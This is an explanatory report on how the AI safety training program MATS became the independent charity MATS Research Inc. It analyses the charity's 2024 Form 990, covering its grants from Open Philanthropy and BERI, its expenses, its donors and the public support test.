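# MATS Research: its incorporation as an independent nonprofit and its Form 990 finances

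## How MATS moved from sponsored project to independent charity

MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is a research training program for people who want to enter AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Participants, whom MATS has usually called scholars, spend about three months carrying out a research project under an established researcher and attending seminars, mostly in Berkeley, California. The program began in late 2021 as a project without its own legal entity, so other organisations received its grants and paid its bills. Since 2024 it has been run by MATS Research Inc., a US charity set up for the purpose.

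A project with no legal form cannot employ anyone, sign a lease or give a donor a tax receipt, so it usually relies on fiscal sponsorship. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, in *What is fiscal sponsorship and why has BHL adopted it?*, describes this as a formal arrangement in which an established nonprofit provides financial and administrative services to a project without independent legal status. The sponsor keeps the accounts, manages grants and contracts, accepts tax-deductible donations and employs the staff, but the project still has to raise its own money.

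The sponsor can do this because it already has 501(c)(3) status. Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts organisations with charitable, educational, scientific or similar purposes from federal income tax and lets their donors deduct what they give. To get this status, a new nonprofit incorporates under state law and then applies to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) on Form 1023 (Lawyers for the Creative Arts, 2026). If the IRS approves the application, it sends a determination letter. In a typical letter, which an unrelated charity posts in Brigham Young Granddaughters' *Non-Profit Status Documentation*, the IRS confirms the exemption, tells the charity that donors can deduct their gifts, and classes it as a public charity rather than a private foundation.

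Most tax-exempt organisations must file a Form 990 every year, a public return that lists their income, spending, assets, officers and board. Very small organisations, normally those with yearly receipts of $50,000 or less, can instead file a Form 990-N, a short electronic notice that gives basic details such as name and address but contains no accounts. A sponsored project files neither form. Its finances are included in the sponsor's return, so MATS has no Form 990 of its own for any year before 2024.

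### Who received the money before 2024

The program originated at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a Stanford group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, and was first called SERI MATS. In November 2021 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended three grants totalling $195,000 for what was then a two-month program for students. The grants went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which was to collaborate with SERI on the program.

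BERI is a public charity that Andrew Critch founded in 2017, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. It gives free services to university groups that study existential risk. MATS suited that work because it ran under a Stanford group's name. BERI also received a grant for another such program, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*.

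MATS says in its *Financial Transparency* that BERI was the fiscal sponsor of "MATS Research Inc." before 2024. The corporation dates only from 2023, so for earlier cohorts that name can only mean the program. BERI's tax return for 2023, as reproduced in Cause IQ's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, is consistent with MATS's account. BERI listed MATS among its own program areas and paid Christian Smith $137,700 as the program's director. BERI also received $881,000 from the charity Founders Pledge for several purposes, including "Mats London".

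AI Safety Support, a separate charity, began receiving grants for MATS in November 2022. In its grant descriptions, Open Philanthropy describes AI Safety Support as a collaborator, first of SERI and later of BERI, but not as a fiscal sponsor. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, had a narrower role. Open Philanthropy gave it $457,380 for office space and operations support so that a cohort that had started in Berkeley could continue in London (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*). A further $245,000 from Open Philanthropy paid for the London extension of the third cohort (*Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*).

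Open Philanthropy's awards for MATS before independence were as follows.

| Award date | BERI | AI Safety Support | Conjecture | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $195,000 | – | – | First cohort |
| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | – | – | Second cohort |
| October 2022 | – | – | $457,380 | London extension |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | $1,538,000 | – | Third cohort |
| April 2023 | – | – | $245,000 | London extension, third cohort |
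| June 2023 | $428,942 | $1,240,840 | – | Fourth cohort |
| November 2023 | $2,641,368 | $732,631 | – | Winter 2023–24 program (named only in AI Safety Support's grant) |
| **Total** | **$6,320,705** | **$3,511,471** | **$702,380** | |

The dates are when Open Philanthropy made the awards, and the money may have arrived later. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* confirm the dates of two of the larger awards. Several lines combine two or three grants, and Open Philanthropy revised the April 2022 figure in January 2023.

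The awards total about $10.5 million. BERI received 60% of that and AI Safety Support a third, so BERI's returns alone would leave out a large part of the program's early finances. For the fourth cohort, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support almost three times what it gave BERI, but for the next round it gave BERI more than three times what it gave AI Safety Support.

MATS was also large relative to its sponsor. The two 2023 awards to BERI total $3.07 million, or 42% of the $7.27 million in revenue BERI reported for that year. The comparison is rough because BERI may have booked part of the money in a different year.

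Open Philanthropy's grant descriptions no longer mention SERI from November 2023. In describing its grants to BERI and AI Safety Support that month, Open Philanthropy said the two organizations were collaborating on the "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) program". The earlier descriptions mention only AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend), while these also mention governance and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model.

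At least one other funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, supported the program early on. *April 2023*, a payout report from the fund (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), lists a grant of $316,000 for SERI MATS in June 2022. It names an individual, Victor Warlop, as the applicant, so it is unclear which organisation received the money. The program had seven mentors at the time of the grant and 15 by the time of the report. The report also lists a $3,600 grant to Oliver Zhang in February 2022 for an alignment theory mentorship program with Evan Hubinger, one of the seven mentors. That program was probably MATS in its first form, though the entry does not use the name. Open Philanthropy, MATS's main backer, supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022.

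### Incorporation and the handover from BERI

MATS publishes its articles of incorporation, bylaws, Form 1023 application, IRS determination letter and 990-N for 2023, but lists them without dates. The best public source for when it incorporated is its 2024 return, which gives 2023 as the year of formation and California as the state of legal domicile. Siviq, a website on nonprofit finances, republishes the return's data.

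MATS Research must have applied to the IRS after filing its articles, because an organisation has to exist before it can apply, and the IRS's letter came after that. The letter's exact date matters less than it might seem, because if a charity applies within 27 months of its formation, the IRS normally treats it as exempt from the day it was formed. Gifts made while the application is pending are therefore still deductible once the IRS approves it. On its 2024 return, MATS Research ticked the box for a public charity in its first five years, when the IRS does not yet apply its numerical test of how widely a charity's support is spread.

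The new corporation seems to have had no assets or operations in 2023. It filed only a Form 990-N for that year, and every opening balance and prior-year figure on its 2024 return is zero. Meanwhile, BERI was still receiving grants for the program and paying the program's director. MATS therefore became independent some months after it incorporated.

The money began to move in January 2024. MATS lists four payments from BERI in the first half of that year:

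- $1,000 on 29 January
- $499,000 on 2 February
- $500,000 on 10 May
- $500,000 on 3 June

The first payment looks like a trial transfer, since the first two add up to exactly $500,000. The four total $1.5 million, and another $450,000 followed in March 2025. On its own return for 2024, as Siviq reproduces it, BERI reported $1,521,400 to MATS Research under the heading "Sub Grant Award". That is about a fifth of BERI's spending that year and $21,400 more than the four payments on MATS's list. Neither record accounts for the difference.

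The heading suggests that BERI was passing on money that funders had already given it for MATS. The most likely source is the $2.64 million that Open Philanthropy awarded two months before the first transfer, although neither organisation links the payments to a particular grant.

Christian Smith, whom BERI had employed as director of the MATS program in 2023, also moved to MATS Research, where he became co-executive director alongside Ryan Kidd. Open Philanthropy funded the new charity directly through *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. But AI Safety Support received a further award in May 2024, under Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, so not all of the program's money went to MATS Research.

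### Possible reasons for the separation

Neither organisation explains the change where one would most expect it to. On its transparency page, MATS mentions the sponsorship and its "independent incorporation" without further explanation. In a forum post introducing its goals for the year, BERI (2024) did not mention MATS. It said its main focus was helping university research groups, of which it then had 37, and that its full-time core staff had just grown from one person to two.

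That post does help explain why MATS and its sponsor might have separated. By the end of 2023, MATS no longer carried a university group's name, and it was a big operation for a sponsor with a core staff of two to manage. But this explanation is inferred from circumstances, and either side, or a funder, could have initiated the separation.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fiscal Sponsorship Is on the Rise* describes Vote Early Day, a sponsored project whose accounting, payroll and human resources a larger nonprofit handles. The project's leader told the Chronicle that this lets him concentrate on the program. There is a strong case for such an arrangement when a new project may last only one summer, as MATS might have in 2021.

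The drawbacks of sponsorship tend to grow with the project. Sponsors commonly charge a percentage of income (BERI may or may not have charged MATS). The sponsor also legally controls the money and employs the staff, so its board makes the final decisions on both, and problems at the sponsor can affect its projects. A project that leaves gains control of its budget and hiring and can show funders its own accounts, but it also takes on the paperwork. MATS Research had to find a board, and in 2024 it paid $34,770 for accounting and $12,639 for legal services.

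### The board and the British company

MATS Research reported three voting board members for 2024: Joshua Jacobson (president), Michael Aird (secretary) and Abigail Olvera (treasurer). Each served without pay for about an hour a week. The charity classed all three as independent, which on Form 990 broadly means that they take no salary from it and have no significant business dealings with it. Kidd and Smith, who worked full time and drew salaries, are officers without a vote on the board.

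On paper, this gives the board power over the two people who run the program. Under the policies that MATS Research described in its return, the board or a compensation committee must approve pay before the first payment. Anyone with a financial interest in a decision must disclose it and leave the room while the board decides whether there is a conflict. But the board's part in financial reporting was limited in the first year. The charity had its accounts independently audited but reported no committee to oversee the audit. It also reported that not all board members had received a copy of the return before filing; a co-executive director approved the final version. Neither practice breaks any rule, and both are fairly common in a young charity.

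MATS has since added a second legal entity, MATS Research UK Ltd, with a registered address in central London. It is a private company limited by guarantee, a form that British nonprofits often use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and they promise to contribute a fixed sum if it closes with debts. The US charity is the only member and so controls the company.

MATS gives no incorporation date for the British company, but it must have joined the structure after the first full year of independence. MATS Research reported no related entities for 2024, though it had one office and two employees in Europe and spent $133,191 there. The London work is much older than the company. Conjecture provided its office space in 2022, and BERI was taking donations for it in 2023.

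## What the 2024 tax return reports

MATS Research's first full Form 990 covers calendar year 2024. The charity reported revenue of $6,308,393, expenses of $2,926,442 and a surplus of $3,381,951. These figures come from Siviq's database, and *MATS RESEARCH INC*, in Impala's database, gives the same totals, rounded. The revenue and expenses in the charity's audited accounts match the return to the dollar.

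### Income and the surplus

All of MATS Research's revenue came from contributions. It reported no participant fees, government grants or investment income, although it ended the year with more than $3.2 million in cash and non-interest-bearing accounts. BERI kept part of its money in savings and earned $132,996 in investment income that year, according to Siviq.

The surplus, at 54% of revenue, is mostly due to timing. MATS Research uses accrual accounting, under which a US charity normally records a gift in full when the donor makes or firmly promises it, even if the money is for work in a later year. It records the costs only when it does the work. A grant that arrives in 2024 for a 2025 cohort therefore raises the 2024 surplus and lowers the 2025 result. Because MATS Research is a charity, it has no owners who could take the surplus out as profit.

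The balance sheet at the end of 2024 was simple:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash | $3,223,081 |
| Other assets | $172,400 |
| Prepaid expenses | $127,016 |
| Accounts receivable | $60,000 |
| Equipment | $34,720 |
| **Total assets** | **$3,617,217** |
| Unpaid bills and accrued expenses | $235,266 |
| **Net assets** | **$3,381,951** |
| – with donor restrictions | $2,943,308 |
| – without donor restrictions | $438,643 |

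The charity started the year with nothing, so its net assets equal its surplus. Donors had restricted 87% of those assets to a particular purpose or period. The rest would have covered less than two months of spending at the 2024 rate. The charity had no loans.

Such restrictions are to be expected given how funders support the program. Open Philanthropy gave the new charity a direct grant for two cohorts, 6.0 and 7.0, and later made two grants totalling $2,321,550 to support research projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort. The restrictions may not limit MATS Research much in practice, since it runs cohorts anyway, but it could not freely move the money to something else.

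Some of the money also came too late to spend that year. MATS lists gifts of $584,000 on 27 December and $660,000 on 30 December. They total $1,244,000, more than a third of the surplus, which would have been about $2.1 million without them. The return does not show which gifts were restricted, so the restricted total may or may not include the December gifts.

BERI's accounts for the same year show the opposite effect. BERI ran a deficit of $1,807,190 and its restricted net assets fell by $2,001,533, which means it was spending money it had recorded as revenue earlier. That spending included its $1.5 million transfer to MATS Research. About a quarter of MATS Research's revenue was therefore transferred from BERI, and was probably not new giving to the program in 2024.

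METR, a nonprofit in the same field that tests the capabilities of AI models, also had a large surplus in 2024. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* lists a surplus of $5.4 million on revenue of $13.6 million. That is 40% of revenue, a somewhat smaller share than at MATS Research.

### What MATS Research spent

Form 990 requires a charity to divide each expense among program services, management and fundraising. MATS Research reported no fundraising expenses, so the table omits that column.

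| Expense | Program | Management | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $886,314 | $398,200 | $1,284,514 |
| "Program specific expenses" | $1,001,411 | $0 | $1,001,411 |
| Other fees for services | $143,856 | $91,116 | $234,972 |
| Travel | $106,090 | $23,898 | $129,988 |
| Occupancy | $28,576 | $87,898 | $116,474 |
| Accounting | $0 | $34,770 | $34,770 |
| Office expenses | $1,531 | $28,432 | $29,963 |
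| Bank charges and processing fees | $24,238 | $0 | $24,238 |
| Program supplies | $20,070 | $2,994 | $23,064 |
| Dues and subscriptions | $58 | $18,492 | $18,550 |
| Legal | $1,847 | $10,792 | $12,639 |
| All other lines | $1,843 | $14,016 | $15,859 |
| **Total** | **$2,215,834** | **$710,608** | **$2,926,442** |

Pay and related costs made up 44% of spending. Another 34% went on "program specific expenses", a category that MATS Research named itself. Charities can name their own categories on the form for costs that do not fit the standard lines, and they do not have to break those costs down, so the return gives no further detail about this spending.

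The label might cover some of the costs listed in MATS's appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. MATS asked for money for stipends, housing, office rental, food, computing, events, travel, contractors and payroll. Several of these have no obvious line of their own in the return. The category is unlikely to be one big service contract, because MATS Research reported paying no independent contractor more than $100,000.

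The charity reported $116,474 for occupancy, which is surprisingly low given that MATS brings dozens of scholars to Berkeley for months at a time. It assigned three-quarters of that amount to management. The cost of the scholars' offices and housing was probably recorded either under "program specific expenses" or in another organisation's accounts.

### The alumni line

Elsewhere in the return, MATS Research divided its program spending into $1,191,653 for the scholars program and $1,024,181 for "general programs and events held for alumni". The second amount is 46% of program spending and 35% of all spending, and MATS Research did not explain its size.

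Alumni events alone seem unlikely to have cost so much. The charity reported $2,971 for conferences and meetings and $129,988 for all travel. Its program costs other than pay and "program specific expenses" totaled $328,109, so at least $696,000 of the alumni line must have been staff pay, "program specific expenses" or both.

The wording could also mean that "general programs" are separate from "events held for alumni" and serve other people too. Alternatively, the line may include spending on the extension program, a further four months of research that MATS offers to some scholars after the main program. Scholars in the extension have already completed a cohort, so MATS Research might have counted them as alumni. Both readings are guesses, and until the charity explains the line, it would be a mistake to treat $1,024,181 as the cost of alumni events or $1,191,653 as the full cost of training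 scholars.

### Costs that BERI still paid

The return also leaves out part of the program's 2024 costs, because BERI was still paying for some of them. According to Siviq, BERI reported spending $3,219,325 on MATS that year. In 2023, when MATS Research had no operations of its own, BERI reported spending $3,722,621, according to Siviq's copy of that year's return.

The two charities' 2024 figures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. BERI's total includes $1,633,000 in grants. The $1,521,400 that BERI passed to MATS Research must be part of that amount, because BERI's grants under its other programs came to only $908,655. Excluding that transfer, BERI spent $1,697,925 on MATS. Adding MATS Research's own expenses brings the total to about $4.62 million, 63% of which MATS Research spent.

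Even $4.62 million is probably too low for the whole program, because AI Safety Support also received money for MATS in 2024. Dividing MATS Research's expenses by the number of scholars that year will give too low a cost per scholar.

### Program and management costs

MATS Research classed 76% of its spending as program costs and 24% as management. The program share is a weak sign of the charity's efficiency in its first year, though donors often use it to judge charities.

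One reason is that the ratio depends heavily on a single estimate. MATS Research assigned 69% of each type of staff cost (directors' pay, other wages, benefits and payroll taxes) to programs and 31% to management. It seems to have applied one percentage to the whole staff, and the 31% makes up more than half of its management costs. BERI assigned 79% of its pay and benefits to programs. If MATS Research had used that percentage, its program share would have been 80% for the same work.

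BERI's overall program share was higher still, at 94%. But grants, which count entirely as program costs, made up a third of its spending. Without them its share was 92%, so grants explain only part of the gap between the two charities.

Part of the gap may come from the handover. A new charity needs accounts, policies and legal advice however many scholars it trains, and BERI was still paying some of the direct costs of the program that this administrative work supported. Adding BERI's $1.7 million raises the program share of the two charities' combined MATS spending to 85%. That overstates the share because it leaves out BERI's own overhead. Counting all of that overhead as MATS spending would lower the share to 78%, though this certainly counts too much.

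The zero for fundraising probably doesn't mean that MATS spent nothing on it. In 2024 Ryan Kidd, one of the two co-executive directors, posted updates on Manifund asking for donations towards coming cohorts, and someone had to prepare the applications for the larger grants. The IRS counts the cost of seeking grants as fundraising. The amount may have been small (BERI reported $4,176), but the cost of any staff time spent on fundraising must be in one of the other two columns.

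The ratio is more useful as a baseline. If the program grows and management costs stay near $710,000, the first-year figure will look like a setup cost. If those costs grow in step with the program, it will look more like an ongoing cost of running MATS independently. Neither outcome would show how good the training is. Charity Navigator's *MATS RESEARCH INC* gives no rating because the US rating service has not received the public data it needs.

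### Staff and pay

MATS Research reported 27 employees. This figure includes anyone employed at any point in the year, so the staff at any one time may have been smaller. Wages for the 25 employees other than the two co-executive directors came to $842,932, or about $34,000 each. That is low for Berkeley, which suggests many of them worked part-time or for only part of the year. Spending in Europe was less than 5% of the total.

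Kidd received $123,879 and Christian Smith $112,551. They were the only people the charity paid more than $100,000. In 2023, when BERI employed both men as co-directors of the program, it paid Kidd $149,845 and Smith $137,700, according to Siviq. Kidd's reported pay fell by 17% and Smith's by 18%.

Kidd and Smith most likely stayed on BERI's payroll for the first weeks of 2024, so their lower pay from MATS Research was probably not a pay cut. Ten months at their 2023 salaries would have been about $124,900 for Kidd and $114,800 for Smith, close to what MATS Research paid them. The charity also had very little money before BERI's first large transfer, on 2 February. BERI did not list either of them among its highest-paid employees that year, but it would not have had to if it paid them for only a month or two.

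### The lobbying box

MATS Research answered "yes" to the question about lobbying but entered zero for every amount on the schedule that follows. A charity must answer "yes" if it lobbied or if it had "a section 501(h) election in effect", according to the question as quoted in Tax990's *what is a lobbying activity and how to report them on form 990*.

Section 501(h) lets a charity elect to have its lobbying judged by how much it spends. Without this election, the charity is subject to a vaguer rule that lobbying must not be a substantial part of its activities. MATS Research filled in the part of the schedule that is only for charities that have made the election. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990) (2025)* require these charities to complete it whether or not they lobbied. MATS Research therefore probably made the election as a precaution and did no lobbying.

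That does not explain all the zeros. The IRS also asks a charity that has made the election to enter what it spent on its ordinary charitable work, because its lobbying limit depends on that amount. MATS Research should have entered roughly $2.9 million, which would have given it a limit of nearly $300,000. It entered zero for both. Either the preparer left the schedule unfinished or someone ticked the box by mistake. Nothing else in the return suggests that the charity paid for lobbying.

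### The return for 2025

No return for 2025 appears to be public as of early December 2026. In June 2026, the latest year listed in both Siviq and Impala was 2024. A charity whose year ends in December must file by mid-May but can get an extension to mid-November, and many do. BERI, for example, signed its 2023 return on 11 November 2024. The IRS also takes time to release the data, so MATS Research could have filed on time even if its return is not yet public.

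In its 2024 filing, MATS Research stated that the public could get its financial statements through its website, the charity database GuideStar and the IRS. But in October 2026, its transparency page listed neither the audited accounts nor a Form 990 for either year.

The 2025 return should show a much larger organisation. The cash gifts MATS lists for that year add up to about $20.9 million, more than three times its 2024 revenue.

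## Who funds MATS, checked against the return

Charities report their large donors to the IRS on Schedule B of Form 990, but the public copy usually omits the names. In Siviq's data for MATS Research, "RESTRICTED" replaces every donor's name, address and amount. The best substitute is the donor list on MATS's transparency page, which covers cash gifts in 2024 and 2025. MATS compiled the list itself, but readers can compare its total with the return and many of its entries with funders' own records.

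Much of the money came through other charities, often from donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor puts money in, gets an immediate tax deduction and later recommends grants. According to Stanford's *Donor Advised Funds (DAFs)*, the sponsor can approve or refuse each grant and makes the gift itself. MATS therefore lists some gifts under two names, such as Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's new name) "via" the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. For gifts from Vanguard Charitable and Schwab Charitable, it names only the sponsor, so the original donors are unknown.

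The list also includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which evaluates grant applications on behalf of donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

| Donor | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, via other charities | $4,042,029 | $15,453,260 |
| Good Ventures Foundation | – | $4,558,450 |
| BERI | $1,500,000 | $450,000 |
| Founders Pledge | $584,000 | – |
| SFF, via another charity | – | $289,000 |
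| Foresight Institute | $70,000 | – |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | – | $68,294 |
| Schwab Charitable | – | $50,000 |
| Vanguard Charitable | $44,000 | – |
| Manifund | $8,365 | $10,400 |
| One individual | – | $12,000 |
| **Total** | **$6,248,394** | **$20,891,404** |

### Matching the 2024 list to the return

The 2024 gifts on the list total $60,000 less than the revenue on the return, allowing for a dollar of rounding. The balance sheet shows $60,000 in accounts receivable, which is money owed to the charity at year-end. Most likely, one or more donors had promised $60,000 by December and paid it later. Accrual accounting would count the promise as 2024 revenue, while MATS seems to list gifts by the date the cash arrived.

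This is an inference, and it doesn't fit the return perfectly, because a promised gift normally belongs on the line for pledges and grants receivable, which MATS Research left blank. But contributions were its only revenue, so it had no paying customers who could have owed it the money. Two gifts from early 2025, $10,000 from Manifund and $50,000 from Schwab Charitable, add up to exactly $60,000, though the list has so many round numbers that this could easily be a coincidence.

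The list and the return match so closely that any 2024 gift missing from the list would have to be small. The extra $21,400 that BERI reported giving, for example, could be part of the $60,000 but not in addition to it.

### Open Philanthropy's share

The funder's records for 2024 match MATS's list to the dollar. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling $3,382,029 in June 2024, and MATS lists payments of $3,000,000 on 11 June and $382,029 on 15 November. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* records another $660,000 in December 2024 for research projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort. This explains the $660,000 entry in MATS's list, where a misplaced line break makes the money appear to come from a "Valley Community Foundation".

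Open Philanthropy's $4,042,029 was 65% of the cash gifts listed for 2024. Its real share was probably higher, because BERI's $1.5 million may have included money that Open Philanthropy had given BERI for MATS. If all of the $1.5 million came from Open Philanthropy, the share was 89%. Open Philanthropy also gave AI Safety Support $709,567 that October for an extension of the program, according to Longterm Wiki, but the list doesn't include that grant.

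### The 2025 payments

In 2025 Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures together gave $20,011,710, or 96% of the listed cash. It makes sense to count them together because Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is Open Philanthropy's main funder, according to Berger (2025) in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*.

These payments are harder to match to awards. The largest, $11,823,980 on 23 July, is $20 less than half of a two-year, $23,648,000 award that Open Philanthropy reportedly made in May 2025. If the report is right, the July payment was probably the first of two yearly instalments.

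If the award was unconditional, all of it would normally count as 2025 revenue, so the 2025 tax return could show about $32.7 million in revenue, compared with $20.9 million in listed cash. Revenue in 2026 would then look correspondingly low, even if the second instalment arrived on time.

Open Philanthropy awarded $2,321,550 for research in the winter 2024–25 cohort, but no payment or combination of payments from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures matches that amount. The award may include the $660,000 from December 2024, which had the same purpose. That would leave $1,661,550, and the closest payment on the list is the $1,520,150 that Good Ventures paid on 6 May.

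The other large payments were $3,038,300 from Good Ventures on 7 May and $3,629,280 from Open Philanthropy on 12 September. It is unclear what they were for, because MATS does not give the purpose of any payment.

By October 2026, MATS had listed no cash gifts for that year. The list is probably out of date, because a program that received $20.9 million one year is unlikely to receive nothing the next, and any second instalment of the reported two-year award would have been due around then.

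### The missing SFF grant

SFF recommends grants through a system called the S-Process. Each evaluator, or "recommender", estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant organisation. The funder decides how much to defer to each recommender, and software combines these judgements into proposed grants, which the funder can adjust.

In 2025 this led to a grant of $289,000 for MATS Research, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). MATS lists a payment of the same amount, dated 7 July 2025.

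The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) includes $639,000 for MATS Research, the fourth-largest recommendation in the table, but MATS lists no gift from SFF that year.

The money may have come through Founders Pledge. SFF had already awarded MATS Research $55,000 of the $639,000 as a "speculation grant", which it can make before a round is complete. In 2025, SFF's stated practice was to deduct such grants from the final recommendation. If it did the same in 2024, the remainder was $584,000, exactly what Founders Pledge gave MATS Research on 27 December 2024.

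This route would have been possible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has its own donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation but says it occasionally uses others. Founders Pledge's *Giving infrastructure* describes a donor-advised fund program for its members.

However, Founders Pledge had already given BERI money in 2023 for purposes that included MATS's London work, so it could have made the 2024 gift independently of SFF. SFF also does not always pay the two parts separately, since MATS received the full $289,000 in one payment in 2025 even though $95,000 was a speculation grant. The $55,000 from 2024 is also missing from MATS's list, but it may have gone to BERI, which was still paying some of the program's costs.

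SFF recommended its grant for general support, which would normally leave MATS Research free to spend it as it chose. But the charity's balance sheet at the end of the year, four days after the Founders Pledge gift, shows only $438,643 in unrestricted net assets, which is less than the gift. This could happen if its other unrestricted funds were in deficit, or if the gift was restricted to a later period.

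An exact match on an amount like $584,000 is unlikely to be chance, so Tallinn's money probably funded the gift. But the link is unconfirmed, because none of SFF, Founders Pledge or MATS states it.

Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also thought MATS could use more than Tallinn was giving. SFF simulated larger budgets to guide other donors in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024). MATS Research would have received another $220,000 if the round had been $5 million larger, and $440,000 if it had been $10 million larger.

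The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not list MATS among the grants for its 2026 round. The fund warns that the list may be missing recent recommendations, and it does not say whether MATS applied.

### Manifund and the computing credits

Manifund's parent charity, Manifold for Charity, reported giving MATS Research $279,583 in its 2024 filing, according to the grants database Grantable. It was the largest grant the charity reported that year. MATS lists only $8,365 from Manifund in 2024 and $10,400 in 2025.

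MATS probably did not leave the remaining $271,218 off its list, because the listed gifts and the $60,000 receivable already account for all of its 2024 revenue. The money may instead have gone to BERI or AI Safety Support, with Manifund naming the program it was meant for rather than the organisation that received it. Grantable gives the purpose as "MATS Program", which fits this explanation. Alternatively, Manifund and MATS Research may have recorded the money in different years, although MATS Research had no operations of its own before 2024.

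The second mismatch is smaller. MATS lists an estimated $35,000 in credits from the AI company Anthropic in late 2024, for using its models through an API (which lets other software call them). MATS Research reported no non-cash gifts that year. It may have treated the credits as a donated service, which Form 990 excludes from revenue. But it also reported no donated services when reconciling the return with its audited accounts, so the credits seem to be missing from both the return and the accounts. MATS Research may have considered them too small to record, or Anthropic may have given them directly to scholars.

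MATS has since listed credits from Google, worth an estimated $100,000, and research grants of unstated value from Thinking Machines, both in November 2025. In March 2026 it added $120,000 in access to OpenAI's products. These gifts may matter to scholars whose experiments need a lot of computing, but they are small compared with its cash funding.

### The public support test

US tax law treats a charity as either a public charity or a private foundation, and private foundations face stricter rules. A charity like MATS Research normally remains a public charity if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public. If the share is lower but at least 10%, it may still qualify on other evidence.

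Under the test, most donors can each add no more than 2% of the charity's total support to the public share. Gifts from government bodies and publicly supported charities generally count in full.

Schedule A of the return contains the calculation for 2024:

- Total support was $6,308,394, so the 2% cap was $126,168.
- MATS Research excluded $457,832 as being above the cap.
- The remaining $5,850,562 counted as public support, which is 92.7% of the total.

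The return omits the percentage because MATS Research was still in its first five years. The excluded amount is exactly the $584,000 Founders Pledge gift minus the cap, so MATS Research capped that gift and counted everything else in full, including Open Philanthropy's $4 million.

That is possible because Open Philanthropy's money legally came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity with many donors. A grant recommended from a donor-advised fund is a gift from the fund's sponsor, and it can count in full even if one person originally supplied all the money. BERI's gifts qualify on similar grounds.

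It is less clear why MATS Research capped the Founders Pledge gift, since Founders Pledge is also a charity. The preparer may have thought Founders Pledge was the wrong type of charity for the exemption, or may have attributed the gift to the donor behind it. The cap may also have been a mistake, in which case it made MATS Research's public share look smaller than it was.

The result depends heavily on the route the money took. If the test had treated Open Philanthropy as a single capped donor, the public share would have been about 31%, just below the one-third threshold. Counting BERI's $1.5 million as Open Philanthropy's money too would have reduced it to about 7%. A charity that depends on one funder can therefore still score 92.7%.

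The 2025 result should be lower because Good Ventures Foundation gave $4,558,450 directly. It is a private foundation, so most of that money will exceed the cap. The listed cash gifts for 2025 and the 2024 figures on the return would give a public share of about 85% over the two years, still far above the threshold.

### Reliance on one funder

MATS has not become less dependent on Open Philanthropy since it left BERI. Money from sources other than Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and BERI fell from $706,365 in 2024 to $429,694 in 2025. The 2025 amount would have covered less than two months of MATS Research's spending at the 2024 rate.

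MATS does not discuss this reliance on its transparency page, and neither does Open Philanthropy in its grant descriptions. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities or decided the program was no longer worth the cost, other current donors could not come close to replacing its money. Even without any threat to withdraw, a charity in this position has a reason to plan around what its main funder values.

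But a single large funder can make a charity's finances more predictable. A two-year award lets MATS plan cohorts well ahead and spend less staff time raising money. The 2024 surplus also gave MATS some protection, though donors had restricted most of the money.

Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote in March 2025 that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending its founders had planned. Open Philanthropy also aimed to work with other funders. New donors could share the cost of MATS, but if they relied on Coefficient Giving's advice, the same staff would still decide whether to support the program.

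The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a partly separate source of money and judgement, though less so than before. It names Moskovitz alongside Tallinn as a funder of many of its 2026 grants, so some of its money now comes from the fortune behind Good Ventures. In 2025 it introduced matching pledges, which pay out only when a charity raises money from others. SFF says this was partly to make grantees' fundraising more robust and independent. METR received a matching pledge of up to $428,000, while MATS's $289,000 had no matching requirement.

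## Where scholar stipends and mentor costs appear

MATS scholars receive a stipend, housing and meals, yet MATS Research reported paying no grants in 2024. According to Siviq's copy of the return, it answered "no" to both questions about whether it had reported more than $5,000 in grants to individuals, one covering the United States and the other covering individuals abroad. None of the return's expense lines mentions stipends or mentors.

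A stipend for independent research would normally count as a grant to an individual on Form 990. So either another organisation paid the stipends or MATS Research recorded them under a different heading. The evidence strongly suggests that another organisation, AI Safety Support, paid them.

### Evidence that AI Safety Support paid

In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, MATS staff utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that MATS did not fund scholars directly, apart from providing offices and housing and reimbursing travel and computing costs. The stipends were grants that AI Safety Support offered to scholars who completed the program. The two organisations set the rate together at $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month.

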